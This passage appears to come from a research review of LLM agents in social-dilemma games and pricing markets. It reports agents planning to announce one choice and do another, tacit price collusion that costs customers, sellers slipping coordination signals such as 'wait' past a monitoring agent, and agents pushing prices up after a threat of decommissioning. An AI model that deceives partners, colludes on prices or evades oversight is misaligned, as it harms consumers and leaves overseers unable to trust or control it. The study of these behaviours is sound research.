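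One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, a net gain of $3.80 whatever the others order, but the other four also pay $1.20 more each.

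A round might go as follows:

1. **Plan.** An agent writes privately that it will announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one.
2. **Announcement.** The agents speak in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. All five say "cheap".
3. **Action.** The agent orders the expensive dish and the others keep their word. The bill is $16, or $3.20 each, so the agent gains $6.80 and the others $1.80.
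4. **Reflection.** The program reveals every announcement, order and payoff. The agents rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and each agent's ratings go into its next planning prompt.

Shi and colleagues count this as a planned break, because the agent announced something other than what it planned and then didn't do what it had announced. If the agent had planned to order the cheap dish, announced that plan and then changed its mind, they would count the break as impulsive.

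### How often agents broke their word

The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke, followed in brackets by the share of those breaks that they had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| El Farol: a bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
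| Commons: everyone gets nothing if the group catches too many fish | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one agent must give up a reward or all lose | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across the 18 combinations, agents broke 49% of their announcements and had planned 79% of those breaks. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude always did what it announced in the weakest-link game, where all its agents made the maximum effort, but it broke most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

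"Planned" may be too strong a word for some of these breaks. The first prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two may differ. Later prompts include the agent's own plan, so a model that merely continues the text will tend to carry the plan out. Shi and colleagues accept that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. In a companion study of single rounds, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting agents choose them. Models still broke them in 56.6% of scenarios, but mostly without acknowledging it in their written reasoning.

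Agents can break an announcement without acting selfishly. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents did the reverse and broke their announcements about as often, but they earned $2.00 a round while Llama agents earned $2.99. In the games where agents choose a number, such as how many fish to take, taking fewer than announced also counts as breaking the announcement.

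### Honesty improved without cooperation

Some agents kept breaking their promises to the end, while others almost stopped after a round or two. The table compares the first and last rounds in two of the games. In the Diner's Dilemma, a payoff of 2 means everyone defected, and 3 means everyone cooperated. In the public goods game, the equivalent payoffs are 5 and 7.5.

| Game and model | Announcements broken, first → last round | Payoff, first → last round |
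|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% → 92% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude | 100% → 21% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama | 96% → 98% | 2.96 → 3.00 |
| Public goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| Public goods, Claude | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
| Public goods, Llama | 89% → 90% | 5.99 → 5.21 |

Claude became more honest in the Diner's Dilemma but no more cooperative. It still ordered the expensive dish almost every time, but it began to say so. Its agents' trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92 out of 5, although their payoffs did not improve.

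In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both became honest. But the payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 agents ended up contributing almost nothing and truthfully saying so, while Claude agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about two of their five tokens. The fall in broken promises alone therefore does not show whether a group has begun to cooperate.

Only GPT-5.2 agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma became clearly less honest over time. They went against 10% of their announcements in the first round and 33% in the last.

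### Who gained in mixed groups

When every agent in a group is a copy of the same model, any gain one makes by lying comes at the expense of another copy. Shi and colleagues therefore also placed one or two agents of one model in a group of agents of another model. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first earned $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, while they earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02, while they earned $2.62 each. The gap was wider in both groups when the Llama agent spoke last, after hearing all the others. Claude and GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.00 each when grouped together.

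Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other two treated them as cheap talk. The payoffs allow a simpler account. If the other four always order the expensive dish, and Llama orders the cheap one in a share *f* of rounds, then:

- Llama earns 2 − 3.8*f*
- each of the others earns 2 + 1.2*f*

These formulas give exactly the payoffs in the group with GPT-5.2 when *f* = 0.31 and in the group with Claude when *f* = 0.52. Llama's losses therefore depend only on how often it ordered the cheap dish.

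Trust in false promises is unlikely to explain Llama's losses to the Claude agents. Their deception rate was only 14%, so they must have announced the expensive dish in most rounds. The GPT-5.2 agents' rate was 79%, yet Llama lost less to them. Perhaps Llama tended to order the cheap dish whatever the others announced, as it did almost every time when playing with copies of itself. Replaying these rounds with different announcements, as Lorè and colleagues did with messages, would show whether the announcements affected Llama's orders.

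The pattern also reversed when the group had two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents then earned $4.38 each, $2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents, a reversal that neither account predicts.

One agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. In El Farol, a Claude agent among four Llama agents earned about $7 to $8 a round more than they did. But Llama agents mostly stayed at home and earned nothing even in all-Llama groups, so the Claude agent took an empty place at the bar and left them no worse off.

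### Negotiating how many fish to take

A group that shares a resource has to agree both to limit its use and on what the limit should be. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running the same model repeatedly harvest a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, and can talk to each other. If the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and whatever remains after each harvest doubles by the next month, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes, the five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, and these grow back to 50.

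A one-word message would be of little use here because the agents have to work out how large a catch the lake can sustain, divide it, and decide what to do about any agent that takes more than its share. Piatti and colleagues found that communication was key to success, but even the best model at the time had a survival rate below 54%.

Agents may also overuse the resource because they lack foresight. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to address this. It tells agents at harvest time that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The experimenter thus supplies the number that the agents would otherwise have to negotiate. Later studies, including *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), use the simulation to examine more elaborate rules.

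The commons game in *When Agents Lie* gives some evidence about newer models, though the lake resets each round and the study had no version without messages for comparison. Five agents could safely take three fish each. Shi and colleagues report average catches of 1.12 for GPT-5.2 and 1.15 for Claude, counting a collapse as zero. Claude's average in the first round was 0, so the lake almost certainly collapsed in that round in all 20 games. Llama, which kept its word 90% of the time in this game, averaged 2.05. Newer models can therefore overuse a shared resource even when all of them have announced their catch in advance.

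### Can a steady liar be stable?

An agent can break its promises and still count as stable, because the usual measure of stability, the switching rate, doesn't include what agents say. A GPT-5.2 agent that announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one in all ten rounds has a switching rate of 0, the same as an agent that keeps its promise every time. Honesty should therefore be recorded as well as stability, cooperation and payoff.

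An agent that always lies can also be easier to predict than one that lies sometimes. If an agent varies its choice between two dishes but always announces the wrong one, its partners can predict the choice by reversing the announcement. If it breaks half its announcements at random, its partners can't learn anything from them. GPT-5.2 broke 49% of its announcements in El Farol.

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents had stopped fooling one another. Their average trust rating was 1.17 out of 5, and all of them ordered the expensive dish. Each earned exactly $2.00 in every round, a third less than if all five had kept their word. This closely resembles the "babbling" equilibrium of cheap talk theory.

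## Prompt wording and seller communication in markets

Cooperation in the pairwise games benefited the players, and the experiments counted no one else. In a market, sellers who cooperate by keeping prices high take money from customers, who are not players and have no payoffs. Lorè and Heydari valued stability because a designer can correct a steady pattern of behaviour. But when that pattern is a high price, stability adds to the harm, and the firms that profit have little reason to correct it.

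Sellers can also choose among hundreds of prices. An agent that changes its price by a cent every round has a switching rate of 1, so experimenters instead measure how high prices are, how they change over time and how much they differ between sellers.

### A pricing duopoly

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 periods. The firms set prices simultaneously in each period. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand worked and could not send messages.

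With a production cost of $1 per unit, a firm sells:

100 × *x* / (*x* + *y* + 1) units, where *x* = e^(4(2 − own price)) and *y* = e^(4(2 − rival's price))

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. One benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, in which both firms charge $1.47. The other is $1.92, the price a monopolist that owned both firms would charge to maximize their combined profit.

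Suppose both firms charge $1.92. Then *x* and *y* are both e^0.32 = 1.38, each firm sells 36.7 units, and each earns 0.92 × 36.7 = $33.70. If one firm cuts its price to $1.47, its *x* rises to 8.33. It sells 77.8 units and earns $36.60, while its rival earns $11.80. The table gives a firm's profit for each combination of these two prices.

| | Rival charges $1.92 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
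| Firm charges $1.92 | $33.70 | $11.80 |
| Firm charges $1.47 | $36.60 | $22.20 |

If sellers can choose only between these two prices, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $1.92 is the cooperative move. When they can choose any available price, the best reply to $1.92 is about $1.66, which earns $41.

Customers buy 94 units when both firms charge $1.47 and 73 when both charge $1.92. Consumer surplus, which for this kind of demand is measured as 25 × ln(*x* + *y* + 1), falls from $71.80 to $33.10 at the higher price. Customers therefore lose $38.70 per period, while the two firms together gain about $23.

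### Two prompts that differ by a few phrases

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies, and neither suggested collusion. P1 repeated the goal of maximising profit and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and mentioned that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor.

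Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, with production costs of $1, $3.20 or $10. They divided prices by the cost to make the runs comparable, then averaged the last 50 periods. The average price with P2 was 1.689, about halfway between the two benchmarks. Prices with P1 were typically much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the highest possible.

This effect is larger than a change of story would justify, but P2 also encourages risk and draws attention to undercutting. The experiment does not show which phrase mattered. Fish and colleagues tested whether P2 had simply supplied missing information by asking fresh agents if lower prices usually increase sales. Agents given either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 cases. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain the effect, but a reminder can still change what an agent focuses on.

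P1's advantage also depended on the rival. When one firm used P1 and the other P2, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 firm charged less and earned more. A business seeking the highest profit would therefore benefit from a rival that uses P1, but might not want to use P1 itself.

### How prices settled, and the fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how prices moved from period 101 to period 300. With P1, a firm whose price was 10 cents above its usual level set its next price about 4.8 cents above that level and the following one about 2.3 cents above it, other things being equal. With P2, the next price was 2.8 cents above the usual level. Departures from a firm's usual price therefore faded within a few periods.

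Firms also reacted to each other's prices. After a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a P1 firm lowered its next price by about 1 cent and a P2 firm by 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy, in which firms keep prices high because a cut would provoke retaliation.

The measured retaliation seems too weak to do this alone. Suppose a firm permanently cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66. According to the P1 estimates, its rival would eventually settle at about $1.87. The firm would then earn about $39 per period, still more than the $33.70 it earned before the cut. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the small price changes that make up most of the data, but the regression does not show that it would.

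Agents might still have kept prices high because they expected retaliation. To test this, Fish and colleagues searched the plans the agents had written. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 sentences came from P1 agents.

The researchers then replaced one agent's plan in periods 2 to 13 of the original runs with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its notes on past insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Repeating this with three such sentences, for both agents and all twelve periods in 42 runs, produced 3,024 new prices. On average, these were 0.039 higher than the originals (about 4 cents if the production cost is $1). The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents, perhaps because P1 agents were already avoiding price wars.

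Erasing the notes could itself have changed prices, but the content of the plans must also have mattered. A matching test with sentences about undercutting erased the notes too, and prices fell by 0.038. The test does not show how much fear of a price war contributed to the final prices, because it measured only the next price, early in the game. The effect is also small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between P2's average price and the competitive price.

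### Newer models and competing results

Fish and colleagues have since added two tests. In 2025, they changed P2 to state that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This should weaken the case for keeping prices high, because the reward for doing so comes later. In February 2026, they ran P1 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The table compares the results with P2's, with profits on the same scale as prices.

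| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, P2 | 1.689 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, P2 with a preference for early profit | 1.685 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, P1 | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The preference for early profit barely changed prices. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but Fish and colleagues did not report testing P2 with this model, so it is unclear whether the wording still has the same effect.

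Fish and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's average price as about halfway between the benchmarks, but it is about 70% of the way, while its profit is 43% of the way. If both firms had always charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. Actual profits were lower, so prices must have varied considerably between firms, periods or runs. GPT-5.2 agents charged more than GPT-4 agents with P2 but earned less.

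High prices may also result from where agents start. The prompts included a maximum price, 2.34 times the monopoly price, above which supposedly no customer would buy. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, repeated the P1 duopoly in five markets with the newer GPT-6-Luna. In three markets, both firms settled near the monopoly price and stayed there for ten more periods. When Cahyono replaced one firm's agent with a fresh one, prices rose because fresh agents opened near the stated maximum. This was only a small pilot, but it suggests that agents can reach high prices without any threat of punishment, by starting too high and not coming down far enough. Repeating the experiment with a lower stated maximum would test this.

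Other set-ups have produced competitive prices. The consultancy Keystone found that GPT-4o and o3-mini settled at the Nash price, and suggests that its newer models or longer runs explain why its results differ from those of Fish and colleagues. GPT-5.2's high prices count against the idea that newer models generally compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Agents that cared only about the present priced competitively. Prices can be just as steady in competitive runs as in the others, so steady prices are not evidence of collusion unless the competitive price is known.

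### An auction in which sellers can talk

The sellers in the duopoly could signal only through prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting sellers exchange messages as well. Five sellers and five buyers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. In every round, each seller could ask a price for one lot and each buyer could bid for one. The program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. If the bid was at least as high as the ask, the pair traded at the average of the two prices.

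In ten sessions, each seller could message the other sellers every round, and they read the message in the next round. In ten other sessions, sellers could not message each other. With messages, the average ask stayed above $90 and the sellers' asks moved closer together over the session. Without messages, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

A smaller spread means that sellers' asks are closer together at a given moment, not that each seller keeps its price steady. If five sellers always asked the same price, the spread would be zero even if that price kept changing. Agrawal and colleagues report no measure of how much individual sellers changed their asks, so the result concerns the uniformity and level of prices more than their stability.

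Agrawal and colleagues' $90 benchmark for the competitive price is also weaker than it looks, because it is only the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. With five lots for sale and five buyers who each want one, any price from $80 to $100 would allow everyone to trade. Cahyono points out that sellers in this market gain nothing by undercutting one another, because each can sell only one lot per round. Asks above $90 may therefore reflect hard bargaining with buyers instead of collusion among sellers.

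### Higher prices, fewer trades

The table gives the average trade price and the sellers' total profit. The last column gives an estimate of the number of trades (maximum 150), which is total profit divided by the average profit per lot.

| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
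| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of about $3, so chance could explain the difference. Sellers earned less with messages, though the estimate of silent sellers' earnings is very uncertain, with an interval from $385 to $919.

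If the trade estimates are roughly right, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410. Higher prices account for about $220 of that loss and missed trades for about $350. Holding out for a better price seems to have hurt both sides, and a measure of how closely sellers agreed would not show this.

The choice of model made a modest difference. In sessions with a mix of buyers, the average trade price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to make a sale. The group with both models had the highest average profit, but the intervals for both price and profit overlap.

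Pressure had a much larger effect. In some sessions, the prompt included a message from the seller's chief executive, who warned that management was tracking the average price of completed trades and would decommission an agent that failed to keep healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96 and trade became rare. This was a reasonable response, since an agent judged on average price is not penalized for missing a sale. As in the friends setting of Lorè and Heydari's matrix games, the added text changed the agent's goal as well as the framing.

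In the version with oversight, another agent read the sellers' messages. The sellers knew this, and if the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, their later messages were limited to five characters each. Without pressure from the chief executive, oversight brought the trade price down to $86.24, close to the price without messages. The warning, the monitoring and the length limit were introduced together, so any of them could have caused the drop. Some sellers still tried to coordinate by sending "wait" or a downward arrow. With pressure from the chief executive, oversight made almost no difference to the price. The sellers may not have needed messages to keep prices high once each had its own reason not to lower them.

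### Price-fixing proposals and the missing comparison

Agents may not keep to the prices they propose, as with the broken announcements in group games. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents from 13 models that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a shared price of $3.00 for water. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, but most of these contained false claims, not proposals to collude. They classified emails by content, regardless of whether prices later changed. Since agents could send emails in every run, the study does not show whether communication made prices higher or steadier.

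In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) simulated a pricing duopoly in English and Portuguese. Prices settled above the competitive level although the agents were not told to collude, and they report that communication amplified the agents' emergent behaviour. In *Bertrand_AI*, Lee (2026) released records of repeated price competition between agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with six frequencies of communication. The design follows an earlier experiment with people. These records could be used to test directly whether prices stay up between conversations or drift back towards the competitive level when sellers can talk only occasionally.
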